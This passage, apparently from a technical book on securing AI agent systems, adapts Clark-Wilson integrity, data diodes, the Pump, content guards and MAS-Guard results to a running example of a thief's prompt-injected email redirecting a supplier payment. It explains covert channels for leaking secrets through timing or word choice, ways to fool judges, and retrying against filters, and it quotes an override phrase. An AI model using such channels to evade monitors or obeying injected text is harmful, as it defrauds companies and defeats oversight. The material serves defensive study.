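Offices dealt with forged instructions long before they had computers, using methods that did not rank information by level. In 1987, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned those methods into a security model. They argued that businesses worry mainly about fraud and error, and that bookkeeping is a better guide to preventing these than military classification.

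Their model distinguishes constrained data, such as the ledger and the register of suppliers, from unconstrained data, such as anything a person types in. People can change constrained data only by running certified procedures, and each permission specifies a person, a procedure and the data that the person may use it on. Before certifying a procedure that takes unconstrained data, the certifier must establish that it will turn every possible input into valid constrained data or reject it. Other procedures check that the records agree with one another and with the outside world, for instance by comparing the ledger with the bank balance. Each change leaves an entry in a log. The permissions also separate duties so that no one can carry out an entire fraud alone, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

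The thief's request to change the supplier's bank details would start as unconstrained data. A certified procedure could extract the supplier's name and the new account number, have one employee phone the supplier on the number already in the register, and require a second employee to approve the change. Payer's payment tool would accept only a supplier number and look up the account in the register, so an account number in Planner's message would have no effect. Honest invoices could still be paid, because ordinary code could compare each one with a purchase order and a delivery record and authorise payment if all three agreed.

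A certified procedure can read untrusted data and write trusted data, a step that security engineers call endorsement. Biba's ring policy gives every subject this freedom, but Clark and Wilson limit it to a few procedures that someone has checked. A language model is a poor candidate for certification, because the certifier would have to vouch for its response to every possible text. Planner can suggest that an invoice is ready to pay, but the decision should depend on checks that Planner's suggestion cannot change.

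Separating duties is also harder with agents than with people, who bring different knowledge and suspicions to the same request. Two agents that run the same model and read the same email are likely to make the same mistake, so a second agent's approval adds little unless it relies on different evidence.

Clark and Wilson's model does not cover secrecy, so it would let Planner reveal the company's highest acceptable price to the supplier's agent. *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (Karger, Austel and Toll, 2000) later proposed a policy that covers both secrecy and the commercial kind of integrity, partly to overcome perceived limitations of Biba's model.

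### Origin is not truth

An integrity label records where information came from, not whether it is true. The real supplier's email about a real change of bank gets the same low label as the thief's. A wrong figure in the company's own price list gets a high label. A trusted agent can still be wrong or pass on something harmful, which raises the question of how useful these labels are.

Relaying untrusted claims is a problem mainly when an agent's label is fixed. If Planner's messages always counted as trusted, Planner could turn a stranger's claim into the company's own statement just by repeating it. Under the low-water-mark policy, Planner's integrity level drops when it reads the claim, so the message repeating it gets the lower label.

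Mistakes that begin with the agent are harder to deal with. Costa and colleagues point out that models can misread a user's intentions or make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trusted. The low-water-mark policy assumes that this does not happen. Biba left such internal failures to program verification, which proves that software behaves as intended, but nobody can supply such a proof for Planner.

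Labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that every labelling scheme depends on something that assigns the first label, and that designers usually treat the user's own input as trusted. If an employee pastes the thief's email into a conversation with Planner, the text gets a company label and keeps it at every later step. They add that the deployed form of Fides treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A strict reading of Biba's rules, which apply to programs as well as data, would also give Planner's model low integrity before it opened any email, because the model was trained on text that strangers wrote. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted, as any scheme must if it lets the model order consequential actions.

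Labels cannot establish truth, as the objection says, but they do not need to in order to prevent the theft. If the first labels are correct and the software enforces the rules, no text from a stranger has influenced an order that reaches Payer with company integrity. This holds however cleverly the thief writes, whereas a filter has to recognise each new attack. Planner may still make its own mistakes, but the thief cannot use an email to choose when they happen or whose account benefits.

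Checking whether a claim is true requires other evidence, such as the phone call or the delivery record. These checks also help when a label is wrong. If the employee pastes in the thief's email, Planner keeps its authority and may believe the email, but the supplier will say over the phone that its bank account has not changed.

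## One-way channels

The secrecy and integrity rules specify which direction a message may travel, but a company still needs a way to enforce them. Network engineers use a data diode where the risk is highest.

### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has a light source and a light sensor at each end, so both computers can send and receive. A data diode has a working source on one side, a sensor on the other and no path for light in the opposite direction. Even an attacker who fully controls the receiving computer cannot send anything back through the link. A firewall can also block return traffic, but it does so in software. Story and den Besten (2026) point out in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* that an attacker who finds a flaw in a firewall can change its rules.

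Some commercial data diodes cost more than $100,000, and the main users are governments and nuclear power plants. Story and den Besten built one for about $70 from an optical splitter and two media converters, small boxes that turn electrical network signals into light and back. The splitter sends some of the first converter's light to the second and returns the rest to the first converter's own sensor. Without that loop, the automatic negotiation that starts an Ethernet link fails and no data flows. The researchers covered the second converter's transmitter with electrical tape.

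The guarantee covers only this one link. The researchers also connected the two computers with an ordinary network cable to automate their experiments. This is harmless in a laboratory, but if a company left such a cable in place, data could flow back through it no matter how good the diode was.

Most programs cannot use a diode directly because they rely on TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges what arrives and the sender resends whatever is lost. Engineers therefore put a proxy, a program that relays traffic, on each side. The first proxy accepts the data over TCP, acknowledges it and sends it through the diode with UDP, a simpler protocol that needs no reply. The second proxy collects the packets and forwards the data over a new connection to the destination.

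The sender still gets an acknowledgement, but it now means only that the first proxy has the data. If someone unplugs the fibre, Reader's software may record a report as sent, and Reader may assume that Planner has read it.

### Delivery without acknowledgements

The receiver cannot request a missing packet, so the sender has to avoid losses or send enough extra data to compensate. Story and den Besten measured both approaches by sending 1 gigabit of random data at a time and comparing checksums (short codes computed from the data) on the two sides. In their baseline tests on Linux, 99.99% of lost packets reached the receiving computer but were dropped because the program was reading too slowly and the buffer was full. Other causes led to the loss of about one packet in 50 million. Losses tended to come in clusters.

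Sending each packet twice protects against a cluster of losses if the two copies are far enough apart. The researchers' program, pydiode, sends a block of 100 packets and then sends it again, so losing up to 100 packets in a row still leaves one copy of each. Forward error correction usually needs less extra data than repetition. The sender computes repair packets from a group of data packets, and the receiver uses the repair packets to reconstruct any missing data packets.

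The table gives results for four programs on Linux, with 10,000 transfers for each setting.

| Program and setting | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| netcat, no protection | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast, no repair packets, no speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, 32 repair packets per 128 data packets, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, 2% repair data | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
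| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, every block once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, every block twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

Even with no failures in 10,000 transfers, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Some settings lost more transfers at lower speeds. The researchers tested only two kinds of small computer, and one of them, the Mac mini, crashed after 35 to 71 hours of continuous sending. They could not compare their build with commercial diodes because vendors do not publish reliability figures.

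A failed transfer can also go unnoticed. pydiode ends each transfer with a checksum that lets the receiver detect damage, but the receiver cannot report it to the sender. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never finished. The receiving side therefore has to watch for failures, for example by raising an alarm when a numbered message is missing or a regular test message fails to arrive.

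The lack of any reply is a much bigger problem for agents than lost data, which should be minor. A report of several thousand words fits into a single UDP packet on Linux, and agents write far too slowly to fill a buffer that can handle hundreds of megabits per second.

### Protocol breaks, diode pairs and diode sandwiches

The two proxies also create a protocol break by ending the connection at the boundary and rebuilding the payload in a new connection on the other side. The Australian Signals Directorate expects every cross-domain solution to do this at several layers of the network. An attacker's malformed packet headers don't reach the high side because the second proxy writes new ones. The payload arrives unchanged unless another component alters it. The attack in the thief's email is written in plain sentences, which are part of the payload, so it passes through intact.

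When two domains need to exchange data, engineers can install one diode for each direction. The GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, requires this for two-way gateways between classified networks and less classified ones, with physically separate equipment for each path. According to the manual, such gateways generally carry only highly structured formal messages, which rules out the free text that agents exchange.

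With a pair of diodes, one inbound and one outbound, data cannot flow back along the path it came in on. Each path can therefore have filters designed for a single danger, harmful content on the way in or secrets on the way out. An attacker can still send an instruction in through one diode and collect secrets from the other, so how much protection the company gets depends on those filters.

A diode sandwich is an intermediate zone between two diodes. If both diodes point inward, data passes through the first, is inspected in the intermediate zone and continues through the second. The inspection software has to open hostile files, so an attacker may well take it over. The attacker could then send harmful data further inward but could not send anything back outside or read anything from the high side.

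### How an acknowledgement leaks information

Many systems cannot tolerate undetected message loss. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, studies this problem for a low-side computer that sends messages to a high-side one. Without acknowledgements, the low side cannot tell whether to resend a message, when it may delete its copy, or whether the high side has crashed. Leaving messages in a low-side buffer for the high side to fetch does not help, because the low side still cannot tell which ones the high side has read.

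An acknowledgement that contains only the word "received" seems harmless, but the high side controls when it goes out. Suppose an attacker has software on both sides, and T is the shortest possible time before an acknowledgement arrives. The high side can answer after T to signal a 0 and after 2T to signal a 1. To find out how fast this channel is, let N(k) be the number of different sequences of zeros and ones that take a total time k. Each sequence ends in either a 0 or a 1, so

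N(k) = N(k − T) + N(k − 2T)

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.62 at each step. The channel's capacity is therefore

C = log₂((1 + √5) / 2) / T ≈ 0.69 / T

With more than two possible delays, the capacity rises towards a limit of 1/T, which is 100 bits per second if T is 10 milliseconds. Planner's highest acceptable price, one of 128 possible amounts, takes 7 bits, so at that rate it could leak in less than a tenth of a second. A one-megabyte contract would take about 22 hours. Security engineers call a path like this, which the system's design did not intend, a covert channel.

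### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz's solution, the Pump, is a trusted device that sits between the two sides and holds up to n messages in a buffer. When a message arrives from the low side, the Pump stores it and acknowledges it. The Pump then delivers the message to the high side and deletes its copy once the high side acknowledges it. Because the low side receives acknowledgements only from the Pump, it can no longer observe the high side's delays directly.

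They still show when the buffer is full, since the Pump cannot accept another message until the high side takes one. An attacker could therefore make the high side stop reading, let the buffer fill and then signal by removing messages at chosen moments. To make this difficult, the Pump adds a random delay to its acknowledgements. It tracks the high side's average response time over the last m messages and chooses the delay's mean so that

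average wait of the low side ≈ recent average response time of the high side

If the low side waited less than this on average, it would send messages faster than the high side removed them, and the buffer would fill. If it waited longer, both sides would sit idle unnecessarily. In normal operation, the delays hardly slow communication, because the low side could not usefully send any faster.

The delay follows an exponential distribution, so short waits are common but a wait of any length can occur by chance. A uniform distribution would have a maximum, and an attacker could signal reliably by waiting just beyond it. An attacker who deliberately responds slowly also raises the moving average, which delays later acknowledgements and makes each further signal slower to send.

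When m is at least n, Kang and Moskowitz estimated, the Pump reduces the worst-case capacity from 1/O to 1/(nO), where O is the fixed time an acknowledgement takes. With O at 10 milliseconds and a buffer of 100 messages, the limit falls from 100 bits per second to 1. They derived this bound for attacks that fill the buffer. They argued that it should also hold for attacks that signal by shifting the average, but did not complete that analysis.

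At 1 bit per second, the one-megabyte contract would take about three months to leak, but the highest acceptable price would take seven seconds. The Pump is therefore useful against the theft of large files but much weaker at protecting short secrets such as prices, passwords and account numbers. A company that has to protect such secrets needs a link with no acknowledgements.

*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) later extended the design to a network, where it also had to share capacity fairly and limit denial-of-service attacks. In simulations by Moskowitz and Kang, a standard queueing formula underestimated the buffer needed when senders transmitted in bursts and receivers had busy periods. These conditions are common among agents, since one agent may send several messages at once to another that is busy with a long task.

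The Pump's acknowledgements also have fixed content. If Planner wrote its own acknowledgements to Reader, it could leak a sentence from a private file without relying on timing. The software that stores the messages should therefore write the acknowledgements between agents.

### Each direction in the purchasing example

If the company replaces the link between Reader and Planner with a diode that points inward, messages can pass only from Reader to Planner. Reader's report on the thief's email still arrives. Planner may still accept the new bank details and Payer may still send the money, so the payment test fails. The diode does stop Planner from asking Reader to open a web address that contains text from a contract. But Planner can still send that text to the supplier's agent, because that message uses a different link.

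The company could make every link into Planner one-way and remove Planner's link back to the supplier. Planner could then no longer send private files out directly in its messages, but an injected instruction could still make it delete files, alter records or order payments. The attacker would receive a payment through the bank, without needing a reply from Planner.

An outward-only link has the opposite strengths. Suppose a separate agent inside the company publishes delivery dates to the supplier through a diode. The supplier's agent cannot use that link to plant an instruction, but the publishing agent could still include a private price by mistake, or because an instruction reached it by another route.

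| Link | Can it bring an injected instruction in? | Can it carry private files out? |
|---|---|---|
| Inward-only | yes | no |
| Outward-only | no | yes |
| Pair of diodes | yes, unless a filter stops it | yes, unless a filter stops it |

A diode does not examine content. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for rules about which destinations an agent may contact. Such rules can keep an agent from contacting an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from revealing too much to an approved one.

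### One-way links in software

Agents often run on shared computers, so a diode between each pair would be impractical. The usual substitute is a message broker, a program that receives messages from agents and delivers them. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a broker that lets an owner set any agent to receive-only or send-only, with network rules to back up the setting. Because the restriction sits outside the model, an injected instruction cannot override it.

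A one-way channel must block messages from the receiver to the sender and also prevent the receiver from changing anything the sender later reads. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) shows how easily one agent can change what another reads, even in a formal model whose agents cannot send each other messages. If one agent proposes a change to a data field that a second agent can see, and the system accepts it, the second agent reads the new value the next time it runs. In the purchasing example, a notes file that both Reader and Planner can edit would undo a one-way link between them. Documents that people pass from one agent to another can have the same effect, as happened with the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

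The software must not return a reply either, although most agent frameworks return one automatically. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator calls each specialist agent as a tool. The specialist starts with a fresh context and sees only the text the orchestrator put in the call, not the orchestrator's whole conversation. The link is still not one-way, because the specialist's answer goes back to the orchestrator.

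Error messages also carry information back to the sender. If Planner's software rejects a report with the note "price exceeds our limit of 80 euros", Reader learns the limit. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against giving users on the low side security-related feedback or any other new information when an operation fails. Even a "queue full" signal shows how fast the receiver is working, the leak that the Pump was built to reduce. A strict one-way queue would accept every message in the same way and discard those it cannot store.

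Finally, the agents must not share a tool that lets the receiver send information back to the sender. The OpenAI agents that used a package store as a message board had found such a tool. A web browser can serve the same purpose if the receiver requests a page and the sender can read that site's access log. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports that agents can leak sensitive information through tool calls while their written output shows nothing, so it used network traffic to identify leaks. A company would also need to examine network traffic to check whether a supposedly receive-only agent sends anything.

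Some researchers use the term "one-way" more loosely. *Persona-Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a "one-way valve" between a lightly governed domain, where users can freely change an agent's instructions and tone, and a strictly governed one, where the agent does audited work. Work enters the strict domain only after approval, and full data normally stays there, but status summaries may come back. The design is sensible for keeping audits valid while the agent's manner changes, but the channel is still two-way, and a free-text summary could contain a secret or an injected instruction. The software added less than 0.2% to the total running time, so running time is not a major obstacle to controls of this kind.

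### How software compares with hardware

An inspector can confirm a data diode's direction by tracing one fibre and checking that the receiving end has no working transmitter. Nothing the agents write can reverse the link, and neither can an attacker who exploits a flaw in the proxy on either side.

To confirm the same thing for a software link, the inspector would have to check the broker, the operating system, the network rules, every shared tool and the accounts of everyone who can change the settings. A flaw in any of them, or a well-intentioned update, may open a return path. Two agents on the same computer also share its processor, so one can slow the other down in a pattern that carries information. Xi therefore makes no formal guarantee and says the separation depends on a correctly implemented bridge between the domains.

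Many agents send their whole prompt to a model on a provider's servers and wait for the answer. If Planner works this way, it has a two-way internet connection even with a hardware diode between it and Reader. To avoid this, the company would have to run the model on its own computers inside the protected domain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies in several other countries, advises operators of industrial equipment to ask vendors whether a product can run on site or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

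The company could reserve hardware links for its most important boundary, such as the one between the machines that read strangers' email and those that hold private files, and use software links elsewhere. Software links would still block the simplest attacks, and they cost little to install.

### What the missing answer costs

Over a one-way link, an agent can call a tool but never sees the result. It can tell another agent to do a job but cannot learn whether the job succeeded, and an agent that receives an unclear task cannot ask what it means. Planner could not ask Reader for a missing invoice number, and Payer could not tell Planner that the bank had refused a payment.

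A sender can compensate by including everything the receiver might need. Reader would forward the full invoice, the delivery note and the earlier correspondence instead of a short report. That avoids some questions, but it also puts more of the strangers' text into Planner's prompt, which gives an attacker more opportunity to influence Planner.

Copying a whole collection of data works better when the company can predict what its agents will look up. Factories already do this with a historian, a database of past measurements from their machines. The NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from January 2026, recommends copying the historian outward over a one-way link so that office systems can query the copy without any connection into the factory. The machine-parts company could copy parts catalogues and exchange rates inward every night. Planner would search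 the local copy, so its queries would not reach any outside website. The data would be up to a day old, and a catalogue could still contain an injected instruction.

One-way links suit tasks in which the sender does not need to know what happens next, and log export is the clearest case. Payer could send a record of every payment through an outward diode to a separate computer, and an attacker who later took over Payer could not use that link to read or erase the records already sent. If an agent reviews those logs, it may read the thief's email quoted in one of them and follow its instructions. The agent could then fail to raise an alarm, but it could not send an instruction back to Payer through the diode.

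Regular reports, alarms and backups suit one-way channels for the same reason, as does monitoring in which a person decides what to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. They encourage operators to push data out of the plant to such systems without giving the systems persistent access to the plant. A 30-day warning gives a technician plenty of time to inspect the generator, so the system does not need to control it.

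At the machine-parts company, invoices could travel one way from Reader to Planner to Payer, and employees could handle any that were unclear or that the bank refused. Negotiation with the supplier's agent could not be one-way, because every quote needs an answer that depends on private information.

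## Guards that inspect message content

Negotiating with the supplier's agent requires a two-way link, so the company needs a filter that passes harmless messages and blocks the rest. Government networks use filters called guards for this. Engineers designed them for forms and files with known formats, and the guards' checks work much less well on the ordinary prose that agents write.

### A fixed-format message

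Suppose the company's purchase orders have six fields: a secrecy label, an order number, a part number, a quantity, a delivery date and a remarks field of up to 200 characters. A guard checks each order before it goes to the supplier.

A firewall inspects individual packets, but a guard first assembles them into a complete message, as Smith explains in *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions* (2015). The guard then splits the message into fields and checks it against a schema, which defines what each field may contain. Typical checks, listed in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, cover maximum lengths, permitted characters, and permitted values or ranges, so an order with letters in the quantity field would fail. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends a dedicated field for the secrecy label, which the guard compares with what the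 destination may receive. Next, the guard searches for forbidden words, such as the code name of an unannounced product. If the message passes, the guard sends it on and logs what each filter did.

NIST recommends running the filters one after another, because a message can more easily bypass a filter when they run in parallel. A separate program confirms that every filter finished without errors and in the right order. If a message fails, the guard can block it, remove or change the offending part, or hold it for investigation.

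These checks work well for the first five fields. A quantity between 1 and 500 may be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction. The remarks field can contain one. If invoices arrive in a similar format, a thief can use the 200 characters of remarks to say that the supplier has changed banks and give a new account number. Restricting the field to ordinary letters and digits does not prevent this, because the message needs no other characters.

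NIST classes written language as unstructured data, along with images, audio and video, because its structure does not help in writing rules about its sensitivity or whether to let it pass. Where software cannot decide alone, organisations may use human review instead of automated filters or alongside them.

### A document with other files inside it

A contract in a word-processing file takes more work to inspect because it may contain a spreadsheet, a logo, old comments and macros, which are small programs. The file's name is weak evidence of its format, so the guard checks the file's internal structure against the format's specification. It then unpacks the file and inspects each part, including any files nested inside. NIST advises organisations to prohibit nesting deeper than their tools can inspect. The guard must also decrypt or block any encrypted parts.

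Many guards then rebuild the document, discarding everything that does not fit the specification and writing a clean copy from what is left. An attack that depends on a malformed file fails because the clean copy omits the malformed part. NIST considers conversion to a standard form one of the most effective ways to stop attacks and many kinds of data theft. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends resetting the software that handles complex files after each session, in case a file has compromised it.

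These steps preserve the contract's wording, since the document would be useless without it. The guard checks the wording against a word list and, if necessary, refers it to a human reviewer. It then handles release and logging as it does for a purchase order.

### Word lists and human reviewers

A word list catches accidental leaks, such as an employee attaching a file marked "internal". The Australian Signals Directorate warns that word filtering alone will not stop someone trying to leak data, and Smith notes that defeating it takes little imagination. If the list contains "80 euros", Planner can write "eighty". Lists work no better against injected instructions. A list containing "ignore your previous instructions" would block a newsletter about prompt injection but pass the thief's email, which uses only words that honest suppliers use.

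Human review suits small amounts of varied, unstructured data, according to Smith. Most organisations that use it assign two people to each transfer, because one person's judgement varies over time and because having two makes the reviewers accountable. The second reviewer slows transfers down, so organisations often review only outgoing data. At the machine-parts company, that would leave the thief's incoming email unreviewed.

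The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the data becomes longer or more frequent. This makes agents' messages hard to review, because agents can produce long ones all day. Reviewers must also know enough about the information to judge whether its release is appropriate. Even that knowledge is not enough to judge the thief's email, which contains no hidden content and must be checked against other evidence.

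### Hidden data and free text

Steganography hides data inside other data, for example in tiny changes to the colours of a photograph. Guards usually convert images, sound and video to a common uncompressed format before inspecting them. Smith reports that this removes malicious code but cannot always prevent leaks. The Australian Signals Directorate explains that data can be hidden in valid data in effectively unlimited ways. A guard that handles complex data can therefore reduce how much a hidden channel carries but cannot eliminate the channel.

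Free text is the extreme case because a writer can express the same thing in so many ways. If a message has k places where two wordings would be equally natural, the writer can use them to send any one of

2ᵏ

hidden values. Seven such choices ("Hello" or "Dear", "by Tuesday" or "before Wednesday") are enough to reveal which of 128 amounts is Planner's highest acceptable price, in a polite reply that never mentions money. A one-megabyte contract would need about eight million choices, or 400,000 messages with 20 choices each. Limits on the number and length of messages therefore protect large files much better than short secrets, as was also true of the Pump.

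Rebuilding helps less with text than with pictures. A guard can alter every pixel in a photograph slightly, which destroys much of the hidden data without any visible effect. To disrupt data hidden in a sentence, the guard would have to reword the sentence, which could change a delivery term. Only a person or another language model could tell whether the meaning had changed. An accurate paraphrase would also preserve an injected request, as Reader's summaries do.

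### Injection detectors and judges

Since fixed rules cannot assess meaning, agent developers use models to do it. An injection detector is a classifier trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It gives each message a score, and the software blocks messages that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Paul and Nandy used this kind of classifier in their boundary checks.

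A judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a message or a proposed action breaks a written policy. It can apply a rule such as "Reader may report prices but may not pass on changes of bank details" without examples. That makes it more flexible than a detector, but its verdict depends on how it interprets both the rule and the message.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues noted in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that researchers had managed to bypass the filters and safety training then in use.

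### MAS-Guard

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Oracle, is the most complete guard for groups of agents so far. It combines fixed rules with judges. The system's owner writes a charter for each agent that describes its role, its capabilities, and the messages it may receive and send. A central configuration lists which routes between agents are open or closed and sets a default for messages on unlisted routes.

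Ordinary code checks the route, the declared format and the agent's capabilities, and a model judges whether the message's topic fits the charter. Agents whose software allows it also get three local judges. One looks for injected instructions in the user's input, another does the same for tool results, and the third checks whether a proposed action that changes something is what the user wanted.

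After each check, the software can allow the message or action, send feedback so that the agent can correct itself, pause until a person confirms, or block the message or action. If the checks disagree, the strictest outcome applies.

The machine-parts company could close the route from Reader to Payer and write a charter that forbids Reader from passing on changes to bank details. Reader's report on the thief's email would still travel on an open route in an accepted format, so only a judge could stop it. Pausing such messages for confirmation would make more sense than blocking them, since some requests to change bank details are genuine.

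Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks, four of them for groups of agents, with more than 6,600 attacks. MAS-Guard cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.1% to 4.8% for agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, from about 31% to 4.2% for Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from about 31% to 8.8% for Grok-4.3. All three models did about as well on harmless tasks as they had without a guard. They also tested MAS-Guard with its parts switched on separately for GPT-5.6-Terra.

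| Checks in use | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Routes, formats and capabilities only | 26.4% |
| Judge of message topics only | 21.7% |
| Local judges only | 7.8% |
| Local judges and judge of topics | 5.1% |
| All of them | 4.8% |

Almost all the improvement came from the judges rather than the fixed rules, presumably because most of the attacks used permitted routes and formats, as the thief's email would. This is not evidence against fixed rules in general, because these rules covered who may write to whom, in what format and with which capabilities, and did not include checks such as looking up an account number in a register of suppliers.

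The overall figure also slightly overstates how well the system defends against theft. About a third of the attacks came from OverThink, a benchmark whose attacks only try to make a model waste time on irrelevant reasoning, and MAS-Guard stopped all of those. Excluding them, MAS-Guard cut the attack success rate from 23% to about 7.5%. On ACIArena, which tests injected instructions that spread between agents and is closer to the purchasing example, the rate fell from 24% to 11%.

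Other guards did worse overall in the same tests. LlamaFirewall, which combines several detectors, let 22.1% of attacks succeed. ToolSafe, which examines tool calls, let 10.6% succeed, and AgentDoG, which reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions, let 13% succeed, but both made the agents noticeably worse at harmless tasks. Fides had the same drawback and let 8.2% of attacks succeed overall. On ACIArena, it let only 1.2% succeed, far fewer than MAS-Guard, perhaps because it keeps untrusted data out of the planning agent's context instead of trying to recognise an attack.

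Most of the attacks came from published benchmarks, whose creators were not trying to get past MAS-Guard. An AI coding agent wrote the charters after seeing each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases, a preview of the attacks that an ordinary company would not have. Kachuee and colleagues also assume that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy. For an outside agent such as the supplier's, MAS-Guard can check only the messages that cross the boundary and cannot undo anything the agent has already done.

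### A judge reads the attacker's text too

A judge has to include an email in its own prompt to decide whether the email contains an injected instruction. The judge is also a language model, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection, like Planner. The thief can tell Planner to change the bank details and, in the same email, give the judge reasons to consider the change routine.

A hostile message can still do less harm by manipulating a judge than by manipulating Planner. If the judge has no tools or private files and can answer only "allow" or "block", the message can at most cause a wrong answer. If the judge wrongly allows a message, the company is no worse off than it would have been without a judge, provided that it has not relaxed its other controls. The judge may also delay an honest invoice by wrongly blocking it.

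The risk grows when the judge can write freely. MAS-Guard's checks return a reason along with each verdict, and one of the four outcomes sends feedback to the agent. If that feedback quoted or paraphrased the hostile message, it would give the attacker's words another route to the agent. The software could avoid this by choosing the feedback from a fixed set of sentences.

Starting the judge with an empty context for every message stops one email from influencing the verdict on the next. Showing the judge less of the attacker's text also helps. If it sees only the employee's original request and Planner's proposed payment, it never reads the thief's arguments, although the account number still comes from the thief. Kachuee and colleagues ran the judge on a different model from the agent, which makes it less likely that the same text will fool both, but models from different companies may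 still share weaknesses.

### What error rates mean in practice

A guard that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly stops only 1% of harmless messages sounds very good. Suppose it checks 10,000 messages, of which 10 are hostile. It catches about 10 (9.9 on average) but also stops about 100 harmless ones, because 1% of 9,990 is 99.9. In general, if p is the share of messages that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of stopped messages that are really hostile is

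dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here about 9% of the alarms are real. An employee who spends three minutes on each stopped message needs five and a half hours for the batch and finds nothing wrong in ten out of eleven. People who do this every day may start approving messages without reading them carefully. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.1%. At the 2.3% that Paul and Nandy measured, the guard would stop about 230 harmless messages.

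Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a guard detects 99% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one attack gets through is about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300. A guard that detects 99.9% of attacks would lower the chance for 100 attempts to about 10%.

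Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same email 100 times to a filter that always gives the same answer is no better than sending it once. But an attacker who learns which versions failed can do better than chance, which is another reason to give rejected senders no explanation. After blocking dozens of similar emails, the guard could alert an employee or hold any other message that asks for a change of bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate expects a cross-domain solution to act when the amount or type of traffic exceeds set limits.

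The 63% is the chance that at least one of the thief's emails passes the guard. Even then, the theft may fail, because Planner may ignore the email.

### Limits on filtering by meaning

Better detectors would improve these numbers, but two groups of researchers have proved that some kinds of filtering cannot be perfect under certain assumptions.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. It implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter faces this problem when it must judge what a program or step-by-step instructions in a message will do. The theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not strictly cover real machines and messages of limited length. They argue that the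 problem is hard in practice too, citing the long struggle to detect malicious software.

Their second result does cover messages of limited length. It concerns a filter on a model's output and rests on three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its output in any reversible code that a user describes.
- The recipient may know how to decode the result, and the filter does not know the code.
- The filter must treat an encoded version of a forbidden message as forbidden too.

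Suppose the filter permits some messages and forbids others. For any permitted message, such as "We can collect on Tuesday", there is a code in which it stands for a forbidden one, such as "Our limit is 80 euros". The recipient may know that code, so by the third assumption the filter should have forbidden the permitted message too. The filter must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

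The proof shows only that a filter cannot be certain, so filters can still be useful to a company that accepts a small chance that an innocent-looking sentence is a code. The proof's assumptions are more realistic for a leak than for the thief's email, because an injected instruction could give Planner a code that the attacker already knows. Glukhov and colleagues do not prove the same impossibility for input filtering, and their result does not cover filters that inspect the model's internal activations or compare its output with its input.

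An attacker can also divide a forbidden result among several permitted messages. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for the harmless parts of a malicious program in separate conversations and then assembles them. In the worst case, two different permitted outputs are enough, because the model can use them to send a secret one bit at a time. The attacker has to know how to combine the pieces, which is not always possible. A guard that remembers earlier messages would be more likely to notice the pattern than one that judges each message separately.

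*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study filters that cannot see inside the model. The main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known, much larger amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides an instruction in such a puzzle and disguises the prompt as a harmless one. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model lacks the time to solve it, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

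The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that harmless prompts vary enough to conceal one. It also uses a model that the researchers build specially to solve the puzzle and obey what it finds. Two further results apply to much more powerful filters, but they need a model that cooperates with the attacker through either a shared secret or a public encryption key. Ball and colleagues also prove that an output filter can fail even if it runs longer than the model. That result requires harm that is hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan that subtly disadvantages certain customers.

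No one has shown that Planner's model behaves like these constructions. Ball and colleagues accept that theirs may look contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have often led to real attacks. The gap between filter and model is realistic, because companies want guards that cost less to run than the agents they check.

Using a guard as capable as the agent would close that gap, but Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would make sure that the guard is trustworthy and why, if they could, they would not use it to do the work. Part of the answer is that a guard needs fewer powers. Even if the same text could fool both models, a guard that can only approve or reject a message is safer than an agent with access to contracts and payments.

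### A guard as one layer

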